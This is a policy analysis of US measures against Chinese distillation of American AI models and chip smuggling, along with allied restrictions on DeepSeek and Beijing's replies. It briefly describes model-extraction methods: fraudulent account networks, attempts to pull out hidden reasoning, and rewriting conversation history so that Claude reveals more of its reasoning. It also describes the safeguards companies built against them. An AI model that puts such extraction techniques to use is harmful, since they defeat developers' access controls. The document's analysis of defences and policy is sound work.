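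These numbers are good evidence of demand for American models, but much weaker evidence of distillation. Most of the Taobao buyers presumably wanted to use Claude for ordinary work. A programmer in Shanghai who uses a resold account breaks Anthropic's regional restrictions without training a model. All this traffic makes distillers harder to find, and Chan compared finding one to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

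### The bill on model extraction

Congress was already working on penalties when Kratsios released his memo. On 15 April Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill with John Moolenaar, the chairman of the Select Committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later, the day before the memo.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must involve getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms of service that forbid such training. Breaking a company's own terms of service could therefore become grounds for federal sanctions. Training that the owner permits would be exempt. Officials could infer a user's purpose from evidence such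 as coordinated accounts, or queries whose timing matched another model's development. Anthropic had used similar evidence.

The version Huizenga introduced would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days, the State Department and other agencies decide which foreign organisations have carried out such attacks or supplied the fraudulent accounts.
2. The State Department publishes an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those responsible for attacks in the past year.
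3. Within 210 days, the committee that controls the Entity List votes on whether to add offenders.
4. The president may freeze any property that offenders have in the United States.

The third stage, read literally, covers only attacks that happen after the first assessment is finished. DeepSeek could therefore avoid that vote by stopping before then, though the president could still freeze its property for what it did earlier. This is a sensible design if the aim is to change Chinese developers' behaviour, because a company that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to stop.

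Just Security makes a related argument for leaving sanctions to the president's discretion, which would give the government bargaining power. But discretion also makes it easy for the president not to impose them. Huizenga's bill would require a vote by the same committee that reportedly approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025, but it does not expressly require Commerce to publish the result.

The bill would partly solve the discloser's dilemma. AI companies could send evidence to the Commerce Department confidentially, and the State Department could not publish it without their permission. The government could act on account records that a company would not release publicly, much as Carnegie and Carson proposed for an international body. The public would get a list of names but still have to take most of the evidence on trust.

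Some of the burden could also fall on American businesses. Just Security notes that cloud providers would have to screen their customers, and that freezing a Chinese developer's property would raise difficult questions for US companies that build on its open-weight models. One such company, Anysphere, makes the popular programming tool Cursor and has acknowledged basing a recent product on one of Moonshot's models.

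In June Huizenga tried to attach the text to a larger bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026), but it had apparently not become law by late November. In October Johnson reported on a milder proposal, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidance for companies (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). The president has also told the military and intelligence agencies, in a national security memorandum, to protect American models from Chinese distillation (The Next Web, *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*).

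On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee published a joint report that still listed penalties for "illicit extraction" as a recommendation. Their chairmen wrote that "federal investigations" had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. If so, the government was no longer relying only on the companies' allegations. The report has a classified annex, so some of the evidence may never become public.

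### Cooperation between competitors

A distiller banned by one company can open accounts with another, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have good reason to tell each other which accounts and payment methods look suspicious. They have shared some information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which they belong. Fudan University described this as part of "coordinated action across the U.S. government and industry".

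In practice the cooperation seems to have been limited. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed them to share. A court would probably accept narrow sharing of security information. But it would weigh the benefits and harms case by case, so cautious company lawyers prefer to avoid the risk.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed similar uncertainty by stating that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress wrote a similar protection into law the next year. The Law Reform Institute, which employs the article's author, has asked the two agencies for an equivalent statement on distillation. Kratsios had promised to help companies coordinate, but his memo could not protect them from an antitrust suit.

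### Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and did well at programming and reasoning. About a week later, on 22 July, Kratsios accused the company by name in a post on X. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports three main claims:

- Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models.
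- It had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most powerful model, to build K3.
- It ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

The GB300 is a Blackwell product. Kratsios said Moonshot had broken US export rules and the American companies' terms of service. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. Its headline makes a stronger claim than Kratsios did in the quoted passage, where he referred to Moonshot's "AI models" in general and used the word "likely".

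"Acquired" and "accessed" have different legal meanings. On BIS's reading of the rules, Moonshot's supplier needed a licence even in Thailand, but in July 2026 Moonshot could generally still rent GB300s there lawfully. Kratsios did not say who had supplied the servers or where they were. Taken alone, his claim about Thailand could describe a lawful rental.

Later evidence supports the claim about chips better than the claim about the law. The traces that Will DePue found in K3's weights match Nvidia's Blackwell-based GB200 or GB300. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in K3's development. Moonshot therefore very probably used Blackwells abroad, though neither source establishes whether it owned any.

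Kratsios also offered no public evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot could have used Fable at all, given the two models' release dates. A short gap between the releases would probably rule out much use of Fable in pre-training, but not in fine-tuning. Other researchers stressed the lack of evidence or credited K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Moonshot could have made real innovations and also distilled Fable.

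The broader claim that Moonshot distils American models is much stronger. In September, Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to the company, far more than it had in February (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). OpenAI said the same month that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. These are still accusations by competitors, but the two companies have separate records.

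Anthropic can see the requests that reach its servers, but not the software a customer uses to organise them. Kratsios may have learned of the internal platform from an informant or intercepted messages, or he may have inferred it from patterns in the traffic. If he had a secret source, mentioning the platform could have alerted Moonshot to that source.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House's policy, saying that the answer was to embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it. His objection doesn't contradict anything Kratsios said about Moonshot's chips. Huang also had a commercial interest, since Nvidia gains when more businesses run open-weight models on its hardware.

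### Comparison with the DeepSeek disclosures

The closest equivalent for DeepSeek came in February 2026, when a US official told Reuters that the company had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips.

| | DeepSeek, February 2026 | Moonshot, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the accusation | An unnamed senior official | Kratsios, under his own name |
| Chip and place | Blackwell; probably Inner Mongolia | GB300; Thailand |
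| Timing | About two months before V4's release | About a week after K3's release |
| Entity List | No published addition | No reported addition |
| Other US action afterwards | Civilian agencies ordered to remove DeepSeek's products | Remote-access rule, which names no Chinese company |

Kratsios put his reputation behind the claim, and reporters could ask him about it later. That is a reason to give his statement somewhat more weight, though he published no more evidence than the anonymous official had. Another named official, David Sacks, had accused DeepSeek of distillation eight days after R1 came out. The executive branch's claims about DeepSeek's chips, by contrast, came from anonymous officials.

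The anonymous official was less precise about the chip than Kratsios but alleged a more serious offence, since Moonshot might only have rented the GB300s in Thailand.

Neither accusation led to a published addition to the Entity List. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list over distillation, despite two months of speculation that it would.

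The Moonshot accusation is more likely to have influenced the November rule on remote access. The rule restricts the kind of rental that Kratsios described and names Thailand among the countries it singles out, and officials were considering such limits within six weeks of his post. Moonshot gave them a recent and prominent example. But the Megaspeed investigation and the first prosecution over smuggling through Thailand came before his post, so the accusation probably only strengthened the case for a rule that many officials already wanted.

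### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

On 26 November 2026, a week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that American measures were slowing two Chinese developers, citing anonymous sources familiar with the companies. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source partly blamed the delay on "increasingly effective safeguards against distillation", according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI was hoping to finish the model by the end of the year, but the source thought the new computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

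Moonshot trains its models on chips it rents abroad. DePue estimated that K3 needed at least six times as many Blackwell chips as a single data centre may now rent to Chinese customers without a licence. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expected the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027. The company was looking for more capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

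The rule can't be why GLM-5.5 was already late, because it had been in force for only a week and data centres already serving Chinese customers had until February to obtain a licence. Its effects on both companies had only been forecast, and the forecast for Moonshot assumed a complete loss of access, which may not happen.

Zhou describes some safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October. One stops users from altering the conversation history. Developers who use an API normally send the earlier conversation with each new request, so a distiller could rewrite Claude's previous answers to get it to reveal more of its reasoning. Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its older and newer models.

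A source familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed the company's work too, Constantin reports. The source said Moonshot had responded by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, because the newest versions were appealing alternatives. None of the three companies gave Reuters an immediate comment.

These accounts are plausible but weakly supported. Only one person blamed the safeguards for Z.AI's delay, and that person said they were only part of the reason. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released as a stopgap on 23 November. Such a large increase can easily cause engineering problems, which employees may prefer to blame on Washington.

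If the sources are right, being denied access slowed the companies, but publicity did not directly slow them. None of the reported explanations involves embarrassment, lost customers or fear of further accusations. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot in February and September, and Kratsios did so in July, yet in November the company was reportedly distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy.

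Publicity could still have helped indirectly by building support for the remote-access rule or, less likely given the antitrust worries, by encouraging companies to share what they knew about distillers. OpenAI and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to protect their models anyway, and OpenAI and Microsoft had blocked suspicious accounts before anyone publicly accused DeepSeek.

Z.AI's case also suggests that blacklisting has limits. The company is already on the Entity List, a penalty that DeepSeek and Moonshot have so far avoided, but it was still building one of China's largest models. It has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, though those chips would not replace the answers it had been getting from American models.

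## Restrictions on DeepSeek by allied governments

Several US allies and partners had been restricting DeepSeek for more than a year when Kratsios wrote his memo on distillation. Italy acted ten days after R1's release, and others followed within weeks. Most of the restrictions covered DeepSeek's own app and website, which store users' data in China, rather than the model weights, which anyone can download.

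| Country | Date | Authority | Scope | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Data-protection authority | DeepSeek's use of personal data from people in Italy, through its app or website | EU data-protection law |
| Taiwan | Early February 2025 | National government | Use by government departments | Security |
| Australia | Early February 2025 | National government | Government devices | Advice of security agencies |
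| South Korea | Early February 2025 | Several ministries | Access from inside the ministries | Security |
| South Korea | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | Data-protection authority | New downloads of the app | Korean data-protection law |
| Germany | June 2025 | Berlin's data-protection commissioner | Listing of the app in Apple's and Google's stores | Unlawful transfers of data to China |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | National government, after a warning from its cyber security agency | State administration | Security of data that reaches China |

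Some of these measures fall short of a full ban. Andrew Charlton, Australia's special envoy for cyber security, insisted that his government's decision was "absolutely not a symbolic move", but said people could still use DeepSeek on personal devices with no connection to government systems, according to The Australia Institute (2025). Berlin's commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content but did not block it, and EU law left the two companies to decide whether to remove it. For Taiwan, Benzinga Korea (2025) reports only that, for security reasons, the government barred its departments from using DeepSeek's service.

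### Italy's questions and DeepSeek's answer

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek's two operating companies on 28 January 2025. According to Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025), the authority saw a possible high risk to the data of millions of people in Italy. It asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether the company kept the data on servers in China. It also asked what information DeepSeek used to train its models. That question is about as close as any of these regulators came to the subject of distillation, but the Garante was interested in personal data, not in whether some of the training text came from ChatGPT.

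DeepSeek replied the next day without answering most of this. It said it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Garante called the reply wholly insufficient in a press release (Garante Privacy, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

The legal dispute was about whether DeepSeek was in Italy at all. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people inside it. The Garante checked on 30 January and found that the app had indeed gone from both stores. But the website still worked, and people who had already registered could log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was plainly offering its service in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order it issued that day, lists the breaches:

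- DeepSeek had failed to cooperate with the regulator.
- Its privacy policy was only in English, left out required information and did not give a legal basis for each use of data.
- It stored the data in China, which the Garante treated as a breach of the GDPR's security requirements.
- It had not appointed a representative in the EU.

The Garante ordered both companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect and no end date, and opened a fuller investigation. Ignoring the order could bring criminal penalties and a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

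DeepSeek removed the app after receiving the Garante's letter of questions and before the order. The letter very probably prompted the removal, since DeepSeek made it part of its argument that it did not serve Italian users. The order was weaker against the website because it was addressed to companies in China with no office or representative in the EU, and the Garante would presumably have had trouble collecting a fine from them.

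### South Korea's investigation

DeepSeek launched its service in South Korea on 15 January 2025. Several ministries blocked access in the first week of February, and on 7 February the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the data-protection regulator, told the public to be careful (The Korea Times, *Korea advises caution over DeepSeek use due to security concerns*, 2025).

DeepSeek responded very differently in South Korea than it had in Italy. Benzinga Korea reports that the company admitted partly failing to follow Korean law and appointed a local legal agent. On the evening of 15 February, the app disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's app stores. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) describes this as a temporary pause by DeepSeek while it worked with the authorities. The website remained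 available, as in Italy.

The PIPC announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies without telling the users or getting their consent. Three of the companies were in China and one was in the United States, and the transfers may have affected 1.5 million people, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Nam Seok, who led the investigation, pointed out that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, but he objected that DeepSeek had not informed anyone.

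The most sensitive transfers sent the full text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), DeepSeek said that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance and that it needed the transfers to improve security and the user interface. The PIPC answered that neither purpose required entire prompts. This seems right, because a company can usually find interface faults from error logs and usage data.

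DeepSeek had been changing its practices while the investigation was still going on:

- On 17 March it let users opt out of having their input used for training.
- On 28 March it submitted a new privacy policy.
- On 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine.

DeepSeek also added age checks and deleted a clause about collecting users' typing patterns. It said it had never collected them in any country.

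The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already transferred, establish a legal basis for any other transfers and publish its policy in Korean. Such recommendations are not binding at first. If the company accepts one within ten days, it counts as a formal correction order, and the company has 60 days to report what it has done. On 28 April the app returned to the stores with a Korean privacy policy. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says DeepSeek had accepted the recommendations only in part. Users could now refuse to let DeepSeek send their data to companies in China and the United States, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*. A timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025)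 marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

This is the clearest example of an outside authority changing what DeepSeek did. The PIPC objected to particular practices, and DeepSeek, which wanted its app back in the stores, changed them within weeks. The regulator's chair, Ko Hak-su, said in March that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025). DeepSeek had also given the PIPC documents about its transfers, so the regulator did not have to guess about them.

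The changes did DeepSeek little harm, though. An opt-out button deprives it of some training data, while giving up Blackwell chips or another developer's outputs might delay its work by months. Its cooperation in Korea is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to pressure over chips.

### Whether the American allegations moved allies

Five of the seven measures in the table predate the Select Committee's report, which was published on 16 April 2025. Existing bans may even have influenced the committee, which cited a list of them to support its case. Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices about ten months before Congress did the same for the Pentagon.

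The dates show less clearly whether the first American allegations, made in the last days of January, prompted allied governments to act. Italy sent its questions the same day David Sacks accused DeepSeek of distillation on Fox News, so his interview is very unlikely to have prompted them. DeepSeek's chatbot had topped the US iPhone chart the day before, and the Garante was worried about the number of people using it. Taiwan, Australia and the Korean ministries acted about a week later, by which time officials could easily have read about both distillation and chips.

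None of the governments in the table cited chips or distillation as a reason for its measure. In April 2026, Reuters attributed the many Western and Asian bans on official use to concerns about data privacy, in a story Dawn published as *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).

A data-protection authority could not have relied on the American charges, because its powers cover only personal data. Security agencies have more freedom, but they were assessing a risk that has little to do with the charges. If an Australian official pastes a confidential document into DeepSeek's chatbot, the document goes to China whether DeepSeek trained the model on H800s or on smuggled H100s.

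Foreign media criticism of DeepSeek's security probably did have some effect, as Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the company fixed several of the weaknesses they had criticised. Anyone with the right skills could test the app for such weaknesses, whereas allies had to take most of the claims about chips and distillation on trust.

American officials may also have warned their allies privately. Australia's security agencies work closely with American ones, so their advice could have drawn on US intelligence. In November 2026 Viscount Camrose, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, asked the British government whether US officials had raised security concerns about DeepSeek before Washington published its order removing the company's products from civilian agencies. The government replied on the UK Parliament's website that it does not comment on confidential discussions with international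 partners.

### Washington's messages to other governments

The State Department cabled embassies and consulates around the world on 24 April 2026, the day after Kratsios's memo, and told diplomats to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of US AI models" with their foreign counterparts. The cable, which Reuters saw, named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The department prepared a separate message for Beijing.

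The cable's stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using distilled models and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". Reuters does not report that the cable included a request for allies to ban anything or any mention of smuggled chips. On the same day, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 that was free to download.

Two of the State Department's reasons for caution, weaker overall performance and lost safeguards, had already appeared in Kratsios's memo. An ally can test the model's performance itself, and may accept a slightly worse model if it is much cheaper. The cable also argued that distillers undo the mechanisms that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". DeepSeek does censor its models, but distillation is an odd explanation, because Chinese law requires censorship of any public chatbot, even if its developer has never queried an American model.

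No allied government seems to have publicly endorsed the allegation since then or restricted DeepSeek because of it. Governments often respond to this kind of approach in private, so their public silence is weak evidence of what they think.

Allies had another opportunity to add their names in September 2026, when three US agencies published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers of distillation. American agencies often issue cyber security advisories together with British, Australian or Canadian ones, but this one lists only the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), the US agencies for signals intelligence, civilian cyber security and federal law enforcement. Allies may have declined to sign, or the United States may not have asked them, since the models allegedly distilled all belong to American companies.

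By August the State Department had also drafted a blunter letter to the 35 countries that had signed a US statement on AI cooperation in June, according to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with China* (2026), a Reuters story. Some of them also belong to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI models, which is meant to lead to joint projects and export controls. The letter would tell them that they could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives", which in practice meant a rival organisation that Xi Jinping had launched in July. Kazakhstan had joined both.

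Reuters' account of the draft letter does not mention DeepSeek or distillation. In the April cable, the State Department had tried to persuade governments that Chinese models were risky. In the draft letter, the department instead threatened to exclude governments from a group whose members share investment opportunities. The letter was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether it would change first.

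Singapore and Malaysia acted on chips under their own laws. Singapore prosecuted people for allegedly lying to server makers, and Malaysia introduced an export permit, but neither measure names DeepSeek.

### Governments that did not ban DeepSeek

Britain warned people about DeepSeek but let them decide whether to use it. At the end of January 2025, the AI minister, Feryal Clark, told Bloomberg, "Ultimately it is a personal choice for people, whether they decide to download it" (*UK Warns DeepSeek Users of Data Risks But Won't Ban It Yet*, Claims Journal, 2025). A few days earlier, Lord Alton, a member of the House of Lords, had asked the Foreign Office about DeepSeek's links to the Communist Party, its censorship and its military uses. The answer he published in Alton (2025) also began by calling the use of DeepSeek a personal choice.

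Members of Parliament also asked whether Britain would ban DeepSeek from government devices, as Australia had. The Cabinet Office replied that it already had "a robust set of security policies" for new AI tools, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025). The Home Office said the government uses only "corporately assured" generative AI tools to process its information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Home Office* (2025). If departments follow that rule, officials cannot put government information into DeepSeek's chatbot unless the chatbot has been approved, and a ban by name would add little.

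At least one department, the Department for Work and Pensions, banned DeepSeek anyway. When it lifted its ban on ChatGPT and similar tools, it told staff that they "must not attempt to access DeepSeek AI" on its devices, according to Civil Service World's *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools*. So Britain's position was closer to Australia's in practice than ministers' answers suggested.

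Singapore gave a similar answer. On 3 March 2025, the day its home affairs minister described the server fraud case, opposition MP Gerald Giam asked whether the government would restrict public officers' use of DeepSeek. The ministry for digital development replied that agencies already assess technologies for performance, security and resilience, and it announced no restriction (MDDI, 2025).

Another reason not to ban DeepSeek is that its models are open-weight. A hospital or ministry can run them on its own servers, paying for hardware and electricity but not for the model, and send no prompts to Hangzhou or Volcano Engine. This removes the main objection in the Italian and Korean cases. Ko Hak-su, whose commission was still investigating the app, said in March 2025 that South Korea should encourage the use of open-source models. Reuters noted a year later that DeepSeek's models had consistently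 been among the most used on international platforms that host such models, despite the bans on official use.

Running the model locally doesn't remove the censorship DeepSeek trained into the weights, or any tendency to write insecure code. A government can test for these faults before it decides whether to restrict the model. According to *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026), the European Union was testing Chinese open-weight models in October 2026 to assess their capabilities and limits, as part of its work on defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

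## How DeepSeek, Chinese companies and Beijing responded

DeepSeek answered Italy's data-protection authority within a day and changed its service within weeks in response to South Korea's authority, but it told its American accusers much less. Chinese officials mostly attacked the accusers' motives. Other Chinese companies kept renting Nvidia chips and learning from American models.

### DeepSeek's silences and its technical papers

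DeepSeek did not answer Reuters in June 2025, when a State Department official accused it of helping China's military. It also did not respond to The Information's smuggling story that December, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), or to the official's claim about Blackwells two months later. DeepSeek is known to have rebutted only one American allegation in any detail, OpenAI's, which it answered eight months later through *Nature*'s peer review.

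DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence of guilt, because the company seldom speaks to reporters about anything and most lawyers would advise it not to discuss a possible breach of US law. But if it had rented its Blackwells abroad, it could have defended itself by saying so, since renting was lawful at the time. It may have kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to a way of accessing chips that US officials wanted to block, or to avoid telling Beijing how much it still relied on Nvidia.

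DeepSeek answered South Korea's regulator, which could help it get its app back into the stores, and *Nature*, which could publish its paper. A journalist asking about smuggled chips could offer neither benefit.

DeepSeek published some further details about its chips and training after January 2025. In May 2025, a month after the Select Committee's report, it published a paper on the design of its H800 cluster, with advice for makers of future chips. The *Nature* version of the R1 paper later included the number of H800s and the cost of training, which the January version had left out. DeepSeek also mentioned using A100s for earlier experiments, though its 2024 papers had already described A100 clusters. After comments from the referees, it added detail about the kinds of data it had used but did not release the data.

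DeepSeek had been open about using H800s and A100s, which it could have obtained lawfully. But in April 2026 it apparently named no training chip for V4, the model that shows traces of Blackwells. That looks like selective disclosure, though the pattern rests on very few papers. Many American developers don't name their training hardware either, and DeepSeek had more competitors to worry about in 2026 than in 2024.

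### What Chinese officials said

| Date | Allegation or event | Official reply | Did it dispute the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A Chinese company reportedly used Nvidia servers in Malaysia to get around US controls | Foreign ministry: Beijing asks companies to follow the law, and opposes coercion of third countries | No |
| June 2025 | DeepSeek helps China's military | Defence ministry: "slander and smear" | Only in general terms |
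| February 2026 | DeepSeek trained on Blackwells | Foreign ministry: "not familiar"; embassy: opposes expansive export controls | No |
| February 2026 | Three Chinese developers distilled Claude | Foreign ministry: "not familiar" | No |
| April 2026 | Kratsios's memo on distillation | Foreign ministry: "groundless"; embassy: "pure slander" | Only in general terms |
| June 2026 | Commerce holds off blacklisting DeepSeek | Foreign ministry: Washington abuses the Entity List | No |
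| July 2026 | Moonshot distilled American models | Commerce ministry: no evidence, no legal basis and a double standard | Yes, with an argument |

China's foreign ministry seems not to have commented on the Select Committee's report at first. Its transcript for the day after the report's release, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on April 17, 2025* (2025), contains no question about DeepSeek, and neither does its transcript for April 18. The ministry sometimes omits exchanges from its published transcripts, so a reporter may have asked. It had already criticised foreign governments' restrictions on DeepSeek as politicising trade and technology, according to The Week's *US House Committee brands China's DeepSeek 'profound threat'* (2025).

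None of the replies in the table addresses whether DeepSeek had restricted chips in China. Asked about the servers in Malaysia, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the government asks Chinese companies to operate "in accordance with laws and regulations" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on June 19, 2025*, 2025). He did not say whether that included American laws and regulations. The defence ministry's reply a week later was just as short. The one sentence of it quoted in *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025) does not mention procurement records or contracts.

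In February 2026, a Reuters reporter asked whether DeepSeek had trained on Blackwell chips and whether Chinese companies had any way to use them without violating the controls. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said that she was not familiar with the matter and referred to China's known position on US chip exports (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026*, 2026). She did not mention renting, although the second question gave her a clear opening to do so. The omission probably means little, because "not familiar" is a stock reply. Lin Jian had used it in April 2025 when asked about a Chinese satellite company that Washington accused of helping Yemen's Houthis.

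Chinese officials became more willing to dispute the facts once the accusation came from the White House and concerned distillation rather than chips. The day after Kratsios's memo, Guo called its claims "groundless" and "deliberate attacks on China's development", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026* (2026). The embassy's phrase appears in PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. When Reuters reported in June that Commerce had not published DeepSeek's listing, Lin again challenged the legitimacy of the controls and urged Washington to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology, Global Times reports.

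China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest official reply in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), issued on 27 July after Kratsios accused Moonshot. One of its two arguments worth taking seriously is that Chinese developers release their models too soon after the American ones to have distilled them. This has some force against a claim about one particular teacher model, such as Fable, but less against a claim of distillation in general, since a developer can use an older American model and fine-tuning takes little time.

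The ministry also wrote that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. They may well have, but the two cases are not equivalent, because DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation and Kratsios had objected only to covert, unauthorised distillation. The ministry did not address his claim that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips.

State media used DeepSeek's *Nature* paper as a defence, carelessly in at least one case. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) dates the paper to September 2024, a year too early and before R1 existed. It also reports the referee Lewis Tunstall as stating that DeepSeek's methods did not rely on distilling OpenAI's models, though he had called this plausible but not certain. The article adds that Claude, when asked in Chinese who it was, sometimes answered that DeepSeek had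 developed it. If that happened, it is a fair reply to anyone who cites V3's tendency to call itself ChatGPT as proof of distillation.

Chinese officials were less combative in private. US Commerce officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, according to the Reuters story *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A US official said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, but was open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. This account comes only from the US side, but it suggests that Beijing had not ruled out acting against some distillation.

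### Beijing's measures on Nvidia and on its own developers

Beijing did much more than issue statements, though few of its actions had much to do with DeepSeek. It officially announced the competition case and the summons described below. Information about the other measures comes from press reports, mostly based on anonymous sources.

| Date | Measure | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to September 2025 | The market regulator investigates Nvidia, then makes a preliminary finding that it broke competition law | Nvidia violated the conditions on its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, which makes networking equipment |
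| March 2025 | Some DeepSeek staff face limits on foreign travel, and officials screen potential investors | For travel, the risk of leaking trade or state secrets |
| 31 July 2025 | The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summons Nvidia | Alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20 |
| August to September 2025 | Officials discourage purchases of the H20, then tell large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China | Security, and a belief that Chinese chips had become good enough |
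| October 2025 | Customs officers check chip shipments more strictly | To enforce the guidance on Nvidia's chips and catch smuggled ones |
| November 2026 | Beijing withholds approval for about 600,000 H200s | Preference for Chinese chips |

The competition case began before R1 came out, so the allegations cannot have caused it. The travel limits reported by The Information followed DeepSeek's sudden success and came a month before the Select Committee's report. They are consistent with a government that had come to see DeepSeek as a national champion and did not want to lose its people or secrets. Officials might also have wanted to keep staff away from foreign investigators, since OpenAI had by then accused DeepSeek of distillation, but nobody seems to have given that as a reason.

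The summons has the clearest link to the American debate, because the Chinese regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported AI chips, such as the location checks in the Chip Security Act. Beijing could therefore cite a proposal meant to stop smuggling as a reason to distrust chips that Nvidia could sell lawfully. Nvidia said its chips had no "backdoors".

Beijing may have had motives besides security. The regulator acted about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had taken offence at Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. His remark was a blunt version of the dependence argument, and Beijing responded by trying to reduce China's reliance on that technology.

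Chinese customs officers were checking for smuggled Nvidia chips, something American officials had wanted other governments to do for years. Beijing's reported aim, however, was to make companies buy Chinese chips.

The H200 decision shows how much computing power Beijing was willing to give up. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, cite a Reuters report that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting to enter from Hong Kong. They also cite a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies would be able to tap the equivalent of about one million H100s in foreign data centres at the end of 2026. An H200 has roughly the raw speed of an H100, so

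$$\frac{600{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 60\%$$

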